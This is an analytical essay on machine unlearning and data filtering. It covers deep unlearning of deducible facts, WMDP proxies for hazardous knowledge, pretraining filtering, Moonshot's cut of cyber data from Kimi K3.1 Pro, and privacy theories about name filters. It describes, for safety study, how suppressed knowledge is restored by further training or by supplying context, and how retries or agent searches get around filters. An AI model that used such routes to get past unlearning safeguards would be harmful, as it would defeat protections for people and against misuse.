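The obvious remedy for inference is to remove the premises too. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this deep unlearning. They start from a set of facts K and a set of rules R, such as rules about family relationships. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) is the smallest set that contains K and everything that follows from its own members by the rules. A method that removes the facts U has deeply unlearned k if

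k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

k must not be deducible from what is left. A removal set is minimal if putting back any part of it would make k deducible again.

Their example involves a small family:

- (a) Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- (b) Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- (c) Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.

The rule is that if X's husband is Z (a) and Y's father is Z (b), then Y is X's child (c). The rule fails for stepchildren, so a system that relied on it would sometimes reach false conclusions. The developer wants to remove (c), and must also remove (a) or (b) so that the system can't deduce it again. This gives two minimal sets, {a, c} and {b, c}. Wu and colleagues measure recall as the share of a minimal set that a method removed, using whichever set gives the highest share. They measure accuracy as the share of facts outside that set that survive.

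| Facts removed | Facts left | Does (c) still follow? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | a, b | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| a, c | b | No | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | a | No | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | None | No | 1 | 0 |

The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules, and trained four language models on the facts. They then tried to make each model deeply unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time, using four unlearning methods. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent did best, keeping 77% of the other facts on average on Llama2-7b when recall was at least 0.8. Even that result overstates the method's success. The definitions imply that recall is 1 exactly when nobody can deduce the target, so at a recall of 0.8 there is still at least one way to deduce it.

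Removing only the target fact was much easier than deep unlearning, which could require removing more than ten facts to unlearn one. Among the other facts, those about relationships were lost most often. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved over 80% of people's birth years, birthplaces and jobs, but only about 60% of the family relationships.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to reduce this damage in newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both. The method first searches the model for chains of facts that connect the two people and discards chains that do not support the target fact. It then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and computes a minimum cut,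 the set of facts with the lowest total weight that includes at least one link from every chain. The method therefore tends to remove facts in which the model has less confidence.

They scored forgetting by looking at the weakest link in each chain P. If C(P) is the model's confidence in that link, the score for the chain is

s(P) = 1 − C_after(P) / C_before(P),

or simply 1 if the model now gets any link wrong. The table shows the averages for 100 target facts with gradient ascent. "Nearby facts" is the share of related questions on which the model's answer stayed the same, and "reasoning" is its score on a general reasoning test.

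| Model | Facts removed | Forgetting | Nearby facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

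Gemma got a perfect score for forgetting and did almost as well as before on a test of general knowledge (0.738, down from 0.760), but it gave none of its earlier answers about nearby facts and scored zero on reasoning. The minimum cut avoided this collapse, but its score of 0.690 means many chains remain at least partly intact, and someone needs only one intact chain to recover the target. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to chains that the search missed.

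The Qwen results also complicate the researchers' claim that ordinary unlearning leaves the supporting facts intact. Removing the targets alone broke or weakened most of the chains. Some of the 100 targets probably support one another, as facts about one large family tend to. But when the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, removing the targets alone scored just 0.109 with gradient ascent and below zero with three of the other four methods. A score below zero means that confidence in the chains rose. So whether the supporting facts survive depends on how the developer carries out the unlearning.

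Both studies measured which premises remained, but did not test whether the unlearned model would combine them itself. A surviving chain of premises is already a problem for Ilse, because a lender who gets the two facts about Jonas's sister in separate answers can combine them. The model's reasoning ability matters most when the lender could not make the connection alone.

### What a better reasoner can recover

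A recent case from cryptography shows how far such reasoning can go. ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures, relies on mathematical curves. The American standards agency NIST published a 20-byte number, called a seed, for each of the curves it adopted in 2000. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. The best available account was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither Solinas nor the colleague who wrote the code remembered the details.

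Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model found the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the current time. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* with a program that reproduces the seeds. The starting time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 leads to the seed of the curve P-256.

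A 20-byte number can take 2¹⁶⁰ values, far too many to search. But 1997 and 1998 together contain only about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶, so anyone who suspects that the number came from the clock can try them all. The published seeds had in effect recorded, to the second, when somebody at the NSA ran a program. It is hard to see how a developer could have prepared a forget set for this. The people involved had forgotten it, the story people told was wrong, and nobody would have listed the seeds as evidence of a time of day.

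Most personal information is safer than this, because a guess at the seeds can be checked perfectly by seeing whether the program reproduces the published numbers. Nothing similar confirms a guess that Ilse went bankrupt. But some personal data can be checked. Suppose a filter has to recognise Ilse's Norwegian identity number, and the developer stores only a hash of it, a scrambled version that nobody can directly unscramble. The number consists of her date of birth, three further digits and two check digits computed from the rest, so anyone who has the hash and her date of birth can find it by hashing at most 1,000 numbers.

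So Ω(K) depends on who is reasoning and for how long, as well as on K. Even if a developer removes every premise that today's model could use to recover a fact, next year's model, trained on the same remaining documents, may recover it from premises that had looked harmless. The reconstruction questions in IDUnlearn-Bench, which ask a model to combine clues about a person, were tested only on models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about this risk. Wu and colleagues did find that three of their four unlearning methods worked better on the larger models. They suggest that larger models better grasp how facts are related, which might help unlearning remove related facts together. But the comparison involved only four models, which differed in design, so the evidence is weak.

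### Does derivable information count as known?

On what can be called the influence view, a system has forgotten something once the data no longer influences it, and being able to work a fact out doesn't count as knowing it. Ordinary usage supports this. It would be odd to say that every model trained on the NIST standard knew where the seeds came from, and odder still to say that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows all the theorems. The influence view also gives the developer a task it can finish, at least in principle.

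This view suits people who object to the use of their data. Liu describes one purpose of unlearning as access revocation, which treats the data as something the developer borrowed and should return. If Ilse's complaint is that nobody asked her before training on her emails, a new model trained without them gives her what she wanted. Bogen and colleagues agree that when the problem is a lack of consent, it may not matter that a model can still make inferences about the person, as long as these rest on data used with proper consent. They would treat a saved inference differently. If an assistant works out that Ilse went bankrupt and writes this into a customer's saved memory, it has created a new record about her that needs to be deleted.

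The other view, the disclosure view, judges forgetting by what the system can tell someone. A woman hiding from a violent former partner is no safer if a model has lost her address but can infer it from her employer and her child's school. Likewise, Ilse's lender will turn her down whether the model remembered her bankruptcy or deduced it. The disclosure view is therefore better for secrecy and safety, although the system cannot be responsible for every conclusion it reaches. When the user supplies all the premises, the system adds only the reasoning, which is trivial in the case of Jonas's sister but was decisive in the case of the seeds.

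The influence view seems right about the word "know", and the disclosure view seems right about what Ilse needs. But acting on the disclosure view affects other people much more. To stop the model from deducing her bankruptcy through Jonas, the developer has to remove either the fact that she is his sister or the fact that his sister went bankrupt. Both are partly about Jonas, who has made no request. There may be many such choices. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the facts in their invented families had between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove. Wang and colleagues' method would select facts based on the model's confidence, so it would tend to delete the more obscure one, even if Jonas would rather keep it.

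Deleting the premises does even more damage when they are general. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer who wanted to remove Spiderman could delete everything about comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue. In the health example, the developer would have to delete other patients' records, or the medical pattern they reveal, which doctors may rely on. Where a model is merely able to make such connections, Bogen and colleagues think suppressing the output may be more appropriate. A filter that blocks the conclusion about Ilse would let the system keep the fact that Jonas has a sister, but it would have to recognise that conclusion in any wording.

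## What should be removed when the target is a dangerous skill?

Ilse wants a system to forget facts about her. Safety researchers also want models to lose certain abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It is less clear what a developer should delete to achieve that, because a skill may not consist of facts at all. Ilse can tune a piano. A physicist might know far more than she does about vibrating strings and still tune one badly, and if Ilse forgot every statement about acoustics she had ever read, she could probably still tune pianos.

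### Knowing how and knowing that

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain things are true. Ryle was attacking the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a theory and then following it, as if chess players always ran through some maxims before they moved. The main argument is a regress:

- Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering a proposition about how to do it.
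- Considering a proposition is also something that people do well or badly. A chess player might think of a sound maxim that has nothing to do with the position on the board.
- So considering it intelligently requires first considering another proposition, and so on without end. Nobody could ever make a move.

Ryle granted that many skills require knowledge of facts. Surgeons must learn many facts about the body, but they also have to practise, and more lectures cannot replace that practice. If this is right, a developer could delete every hazardous fact from a model and still leave the skill in place, especially if the model had practised the task during training. To remove the skill, the developer would also have to remove what the model learned from practice.

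Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their account, Ilse knows how to tune a piano if there is some method that she knows is a way for her to tune one. They reject the first step of the regress because people often act on what they know without considering it first. Someone who turns a handle to open a door uses the knowledge that this opens doors without first thinking about it.

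An apprentice can watch Ilse at work and correctly think "that is a way for me to tune a piano" without knowing how to tune one. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the person must think of that way under a practical mode of presentation. The apprentice knows the same fact as Ilse but under a different mode. A fair objection is that "practical mode of presentation" mostly names whatever Ryle thought knowledge of facts left out. Still, on this account, deleting a fact in the form of a sentence may leave the same fact in the form that guides action, much as blocking "Ilse Maren" left everything under "Nordtone" in place.

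They also hold that know-how can outlast ability. A pianist who loses both arms can no longer play but still knows how. Similarly, a developer who disconnects a model from the tools it needs to attack a network removes its ability but not its know-how. If the model is publicly available to download, anyone can reconnect the tools.

Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between knowing how and knowing that might lie in what the information is available for. In one of their examples, a patient with a visual disorder cannot say how a slot is tilted or turn a card to match it, but she tilts the card correctly at once when asked to put it in the slot. Similarly, many people who can tie their shoes cannot immediately say whether they loop the lace around their right thumb, and have to go through the motions to find out.

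In an access table, explaining a task and doing it need separate rows. To remove a skill, a developer has to empty the rows for doing it, and a test made up only of questions doesn't cover those rows. Elga and Rayo think even someone who agrees with Stanley and Williamson can accept this separation, since having information under a practical mode of presentation may just be having it available for certain actions.

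The three accounts differ on what a skill is, but a developer who accepted any of them would want to watch the model attempt the task, or a harmless task that needs the same skill.

### Setting the target with exam questions

In practice, researchers have mostly used a written exam to represent the dangerous skill. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A public test of dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so the questions cover harmless material that experts judged to be close to it. This assumes that a model that lacks the harmless knowledge will also lack the dangerous knowledge.

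A researcher asks the model the WMDP questions before and after unlearning. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should get about 25% right. To check for damage to other knowledge, the researcher also gives the model MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. WMDP is old by the standards of the field, but researchers still use it this way, for instance in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

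The exam is useful because a novice who wants to misuse biology lacks specialist background, and a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be able to supply it. The scores are also easy to produce and compare. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the biology questions test factual knowledge, whereas actual misuse may need other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools over many steps. In Ryle's terms, the exam tests "knowing that" but not "knowing how".

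The test does not measure even factual knowledge very well. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They trained their own unfiltered model only until it reached 50%, so someone could do almost as well as the model without reading the questions. They also found that three other models could guess the answers to roughly a third of the questions from the options alone. Removing those questions left 868.

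They also tried a version that shows the model no options. For each possible answer, made up of the word pieces a₁ to aₙ, a tester can compute

s(a) = (1/n) Σ log P(aᵢ | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

the average log probability that the model gives to each piece of the answer. The answer with the highest s(a) counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n stops long answers from losing merely because they contain more pieces, and the model cannot compare the options with one another. This makes guessing harder, but it is still a test of facts.

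Unlearning aimed at such a proxy can also remove knowledge that nobody wanted to lose. Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method along with the exam. It scrambles the model's internal states when the model processes hazardous text and is meant to leave them unchanged for ordinary text. The model kept most of its general knowledge of biology and computer science, but it also lost introductory virology and computer security, which nursing students and network administrators use.

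This is partly a result of how the researchers set the target. Every WMDP question is about harmless knowledge, so a model can only fall to chance on the exam by losing harmless knowledge. Nor does the average MMLU score give much warning. If all 57 subjects count equally and a model's score in virology falls from 60% to the 25% expected from guessing, the average drops by

(60 − 25) / 57 ≈ 0.6 points.

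A developer could easily dismiss a change of that size as noise.

### Never teaching the material

A developer can try to keep knowledge out of a model from the start instead of removing it from a finished one. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 550 billion word pieces. They targeted the kind of knowledge that the biology part of WMDP measures.

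They filtered the training text in up to two stages. A simple program first searched for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples, could then check whether the rest were really about those subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

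The blocklist matches words, like the name reading of Ilse's letter, while the classifier is meant to recognise the subject, which is closer to the person reading. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so their strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, and many of those discarded must have been ordinary science.

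If the discarded documents are the forget set, a filtered model almost exactly meets the retraining standard, although it saw some of the remaining text again to replace what was discarded. The experiment therefore shows roughly what perfect unlearning of these documents would achieve.

It achieved a good deal. Without options to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions that were hard to guess, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking brought scores down slightly further. Circuit breaking is a method for use after training. If h is the model's internal state on a piece of hazardous text before the change and h′ is the state afterwards, it aims for

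h · h′ = 0,

so that the new state has nothing in common with the direction of the old one, while the states for harmless text stay where they were.

The strongest argument for filtering is that it lasts. Researchers have repeatedly restored suppressed knowledge by training models further, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. We would expect this difference if filtering keeps knowledge out and the other methods mostly suppress it.

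O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models did as well as before on high-school and college biology. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their general tests because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. Virology is one of the subjects Li and colleagues' method had damaged. The experiment therefore does not show that filtering spares the fields closest to the target, and a blocklist that removes one document in twelve probably harms them.

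Anthropic tried filtering too and reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third of the gap between its original score and the score expected from guessing.

Filtering the training data did not stop models from using facts they were given later. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they did well when the abstract was in the context because they could still read it. This is an experimental case of ununlearning. Circuit breaking did make models worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods partly make up for each other's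 weaknesses, although none of the defences held against every combination of attacks.

The question writer was told to make each question trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a good score shows only that the model can find an answer in the text. The experiment did not test whether the model can explain a difficult paper to someone who cannot follow it, which is a more worrying ability.

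O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false statements about the subject, rather than only keeping them ignorant of it. This often raised the models' scores on WMDP. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing taught the models to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a model can improve its score by learning falsehoods, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of what a model could help someone do.

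Earlier researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep out precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of its training documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no precise knowledge. They do not say whether filtering could keep out a skill like hacking, which needs precise knowledge but which a model could also build in large part from ordinary programming.

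### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish its weights, which would let anyone download and modify the model. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Moonshot kept the general coding material. It said that it did not want openly available weights to extend the frontier of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

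It then measured the effect by training a second version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the share of tasks that each model solved in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
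| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

It would be natural to read this as a model that lost a tenth of its hacking skill. But the released model never scored 90.5%. As Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training, and the cuts affected what went into that additional training. The relevant comparison is between two gains. With the security material, the score rose by 57.2 points over K3. Without it, the score rose by 47.7 points, which is

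47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%

of the same gain. Moonshot held back about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest.

The test helps explain where the rest came from. As Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model received a program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint about the flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, this is an open-book exam, because the model was given most of the facts it needed. It still had to read unfamiliar code, guess what might go wrong, test the guess, and revise it when it failed. Programmers do the same things when they repair software, and Moonshot had kept the exercises in general coding.

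Maier writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came along with broad coding data. That is slightly too generous, because by Maier's own account the reinforcement learning included security tasks until Moonshot removed them. But the claim fits the small effect of removing them. The model lost some security facts and some practice on security problems, but it kept a general skill at working with code, which it could still apply to security problems when given one.

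It might be fairer to describe the loss as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts may also hide part of the loss. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of q on a single attempt would give 1 − (1 − q)³ over three, so q would have dropped from about 54% to 43%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. Under the same assumptions, though, both versions would solve more than 99% of the tasks given ten attempts at each, and an attacker can usually let a model try again. In that case, the cuts would slow the attacker down somewhat but have very little other effect.

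Meeting the retraining standard would not show how much of the skill is left. The released model never saw the data that Moonshot cut from its additional training, so it fully meets the standard for that data, but it can still do most of the tasks.

Filtering may still work for hacking. Moonshot started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Moonshot has not said how much material it removed or how much its filter missed. A coding model trained without any text about security might be much worse at hacking, though it would probably also write less secure programs.

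On Moonshot's own test, the cuts kept K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's model, which people could already download. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model. Outside tests are less reassuring. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the released model at 64% on its index of cyber skills, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for a version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

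The change is just as plain in government tests. NIST reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was the first open model to do about as well as a model Anthropic had released in June, though neither completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro had gone through the cuts, and the gap between open and closed models was about the same as before, although Moonshot can still say that closed models reached this level first.

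### When closing some routes makes people safer

One open route is enough to harm Ilse, because a lender needs only one fact. But a dangerous project takes many pieces of information and many steps done correctly, and people give up. A developer can therefore reduce the danger without closing every route, as long as the remaining routes are hard enough to use.

One can write the effort that a user u needs as

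E(u) = min c(r, u), taken over the routes r that are still open,

where c(r, u) is what it costs that user to get the information by route r. Closing a route helps only if it was the user's cheapest. Suppose a novice could get an answer by asking the model directly, in one hour, or by finding and understanding the right papers, in 200 hours. For a specialist the figures might be one hour and three. If the developer removes the knowledge from the model, the novice's effort rises from one hour to 200 and the specialist's from one to three. If the novice's chatbot has a search tool that finds the papers and the model can explain them, the 200 hours might shrink to five, and most of the protection is gone.

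O'Brien and colleagues reasonably reply that someone with the search tool could read the papers without the model, so the model adds little. This is true for a simple fact stated in an abstract. The argument is weaker when the hard part is understanding the text or knowing which papers matter, because novices are worst at these tasks and current models do them well.

Route-specific forgetting is therefore most useful against people who do not know what to look for, in fields where the hazardous knowledge is specialised, hard to find and not deducible from general principles. Parts of biology may be like this. A language model also cannot do the laboratory work by itself, and by Ryle's argument the person who does it needs practice that no text supplies. In hacking, the model can both explain the work and do it, and the software under attack contains most of the facts. Someone skilled can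 also turn one success into a program that unskilled people can use, so making hacking harder for the average user protects less than it seems to.

A company that runs its own model can check what users paste in and what the search tool brings back, which closes some of the routes that filtering leaves open. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a company could also train a model without the hazardous material and let vetted researchers connect the model to a database of that material, so that a vaccine laboratory would get answers that the public would not. This arrangement fails with open weights, because whoever downloads the model controls what goes into its context.

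## Is a person's privacy protected if only some routes to them are closed?

Lizzo and Heck's model passed a forgetting test in English but failed it in Hindi script. They argue that which routes a tester should try depends on the privacy claim at stake. Ilse's developer has blocked her name but left open the routes through "Nordtone", her brother and various descriptions. Whether that protects her privacy depends on what privacy gives her a claim to, and philosophers disagree about this.

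### What privacy is a claim to

On the simplest account, privacy depends on what other people do not know. Matheson (2007), in *Unknowableness and Informational Privacy*, defends a version in which a person A has informational privacy relative to another person B and a personal fact f if and only if

B does not know f.

So Ilse's bankruptcy can be private from one customer but not another. A customer who types her name and gets nothing doesn't learn about it. If another asks about Nordtone and hears that its owner went bankrupt, he knows this about her even if he never learns her name, and he can still take his piano elsewhere.

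Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, agrees that privacy is relative to an audience but thinks it comes in degrees. A person's privacy shrinks as more people learn a truth about them, as those people learn more such truths, and as they have better grounds for believing them. A lucky guess doesn't reduce privacy, but a justified belief partly reduces it and certainty eliminates it.

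Blaauw borrows a case from the philosopher Don Fallis to show why degrees matter. A compulsive liar happens to tell John the truth about Bill's secret. John cannot know the secret, because his source is unreliable, yet Bill has lost some privacy. A chatbot that sometimes invents crimes is also unreliable. A lender who hears of Ilse's bankruptcy from the chatbot may not know that it happened, so on Matheson's definition she would have lost no privacy. It is more plausible that she has already lost some and will lose more if the lender checks.

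Matheson's opponents hold that privacy also depends on what others are unable to find out. Suppose the chatbot would reveal the bankruptcy to anyone who typed "Nordtone", but nobody has done so yet. For Matheson, Ilse's privacy is untouched, whereas on a limited access theory it is already weaker, because people are able to find out. Her letter makes more sense on the limited access view, since she is worried about answers the system could give, whether or not anyone has received one. On this view, the name filter helps her insofar as it makes finding out harder, but defenders of the theory then have to specify how hard a search must be before someone counts as unable.

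A third account treats privacy as control over information about oneself. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, call this the dominant conception, and informed consent follows naturally from it. If Ilse asked the developer to block only her name and it did, it respected her choice, even if a customer learns of the bankruptcy the next day. If she asked it to remove everything about her and it decided that blocking her name was enough, it overruled her. The account seems to give her too much control, though, since she never controlled the court's notice and few people think she should have been able to stop it.

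Barocas and Nissenbaum prefer contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's own theory that privacy requires information to flow according to the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is and on what terms it moves. Those terms can include confidentiality, and also control where the setting calls for it. When a court told creditors about Ilse's insolvency in 2009, the disclosure suited its purpose, but when a chatbot tells a customer with an old upright about it seventeen years later, the recipient and the purpose have changed. A name filter doesn't separate flows that are proper by this standard from improper ones. It blocks both a bank and a nosy neighbour if they type "Ilse Maren", and lets both get the information if they type "Nordtone".

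Schneider (2025), in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?*, explains that the philosopher Klemens Kappel thinks the wrong in a privacy violation lies partly in how someone learns a fact, so one route to it can be illegitimate while another is not. A lender who asks Ilse about past insolvencies on a loan form doesn't wrong her, but a stranger who photographs her in a café and uploads the picture to find out who she is probably does. If Kappel is right, a developer could sometimes do all that privacy requires by closing only the illegitimate route.

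### Why blocking the name might be enough

Many people who look someone up are only mildly curious, and they probably start with a name. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, argue that privacy online depends heavily on how little such people find. They call information obscure if its context lacks one or more of the factors that people need to discover or understand it. Their list, which they leave open, has four:

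- Search visibility, which means that a search turns the information up.
- Unprotected access, which means that no password or privacy setting stands in the way.
- Identification, which links the information to a particular person.
- Clarity, which lets an outsider understand it.

Information is completely obvious when all four factors are present and completely obscure when none are. Hartzog and Stutzman place a blog near the obscure end if search engines cannot find it and only invited readers can open it. They consider a public Twitter account with a first name and a blurry photograph only slightly obscure.

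Before the developer added its filter, Ilse's bankruptcy had all four factors. The filter weakens visibility and identification, because a search for her name no longer finds the bankruptcy and the answers no longer include her name. Anyone can still use the chatbot, and its answers are still clear.

Closing only some routes to a person may still protect their privacy, because what people do find may be very different from what anyone could find in theory. A tester who counts one open route as a failure would say that it achieves nothing, and Hartzog and Stutzman criticise courts for similar reasoning. In one American case, a woman posted an unflattering poem about her home town on MySpace, and a newspaper published it. The judge held that she could expect no privacy because anyone with a computer could have read the poem. Hartzog and Stutzman reply that the court should also have asked whether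 search engines could find it and whether she had used her real name.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help Ilse. Suppose 100 people ask the chatbot about her in a year, 90 by name and 10 by her trade name or a description. If a share s of the 90 try another route after getting nothing, the number who learn of the bankruptcy is

10 + 90s.

With no filter, it is 100. If a fifth of them try again, it is 28. The filter works well when s, the share who try again, is small, as it probably is for idle searches. Stanford CIS (2013), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, makes the same assumption in a defence of obscurity. It concedes that competent and determined searchers can always get what they want, but holds that effort deters everyone else. In another piece, Stanford CIS defends a Californian law that lets minors delete their own posts but not other people's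 copies. Critics complained that embarrassing posts would survive as copies, but the law still makes them harder to find.

Other people also lose less when information is obscured than when it is deleted. Hartzog and Stutzman suggest that a website could settle a privacy dispute by hiding an article from search engines. An employer running a routine check would probably miss the article, but the site could keep it online for readers with a reason to look. Costeja González got roughly this remedy from Google.

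They also propose that people who receive information could agree to keep it as obscure as they found it. This would be a demanding standard for AI developers, because a notice that someone could find only by searching a court register should not become an instant answer to a question about piano tuners. The name filter restores that obscurity when people ask about Ilse Maren, but not when they ask about Nordtone.

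Hartzog and Stutzman want stronger protection than obscurity, such as confidentiality, where discovery could cause serious and irreparable harm. Obscurity may be enough for an old bankruptcy, but it is not enough for the address of someone in hiding.

### Reaching someone without her name

A name is useful mainly because it helps people reach the person it belongs to. Nissenbaum (1999), in *The Meaning of Anonymity in an Information Age*, therefore argued that protecting anonymity means withholding whatever combination of information now makes a person reachable. *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* describes a similar definition from Kathleen Wallace, who counts a person as anonymous in a given respect when others cannot put their traits together to identify them. The filter withholds Ilse's name, but a customer can still type "Nordtone", find her workshop and knock on the door without it.

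Barocas and Nissenbaum add that a company can affect someone without knowing who she is. They quote the media scholar Joseph Turow, who asks what difference a name makes if a company knows a hundred things about a person and treats her accordingly. The "anonymous identifiers" that companies often say they use are unique codes that let them recognise the same person, browser or phone each time. In a shorter article, *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), Barocas and Nissenbaum grant that such codes make it harder for someone to turn up at a person's door with a folder of embarrassing facts, but the codes don't restrict which opportunities the company offers that person on its own platform.

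A company may not need a record of a fact about someone to act on it. The American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had used its baby shower registry, found the shopping habits that went with pregnancy, and looked for the same habits in other customers' records. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because what a few people choose to disclose lets a company infer the same thing about everyone who resembles them.

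These arguments limit the case for obscurity to human searchers. Obscurity works because people get bored and stop looking, but a program can check every record. Effort also deters people less when an AI agent can do the searching for them. Someone who would never try a second search might ask an agent to find out all it can about a tuner, and the agent could search for the trade name, the brother and several descriptions without being told to. In the calculation above, s would then move towards 1, and the filter would protect Ilse from hardly anyone.

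### Three ways for a system to forget

Aslam and colleagues argue against suppression even where it works perfectly. They imagine a state that has collected detailed records of where its citizens go and promises never to use or share them. The citizens could believe the promise and still complain that the state should not have the records. Similarly, a flawless filter may not satisfy someone who objects that a model encodes information about her without her consent.

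The analogy is weaker for Ilse than for those citizens. Their state deliberately gathered secret files and can open them whenever it likes, whereas a court published Ilse's bankruptcy, and the model may hold only faint traces of it. But the developer can remove its filter as easily as a state can break its promise, so she has some reason to care what the model still holds about her.

Aslam and colleagues distinguish three modes of forgetting, from strongest to weakest:

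- **Never knowing, or forgetting exactly.** The developer never trains the system on the information, or retrains it from scratch without it.
- **Forgetting imperfectly.** The developer uses approximate unlearning, and the information may resurface.
- **Knowing but not acting.** This is suppression, and Ilse's name filter is an example.

The order of the modes reflects what a system retains, not how well each mode protects someone. A model that has never seen the insolvency notice gives Ilse little protection if its search tool finds the notice whenever a customer asks about Nordtone. A filter that blocked every mention of the bankruptcy in the system's answers would protect her better.

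Dorian, the man in their invented case, encounters the second mode. False allegations of fraud against him appeared on anonymous forums and later disappeared from the web, but a developer had already trained a model on them. Because his name is unusual, the model links it closely to the allegations and mentions them even in answers to unrelated questions about him. Dorian presumably wants them removed from the model completely. Aslam and colleagues doubt that approximate unlearning can promise this, since it may leave traces and nobody can reliably verify that it has not.

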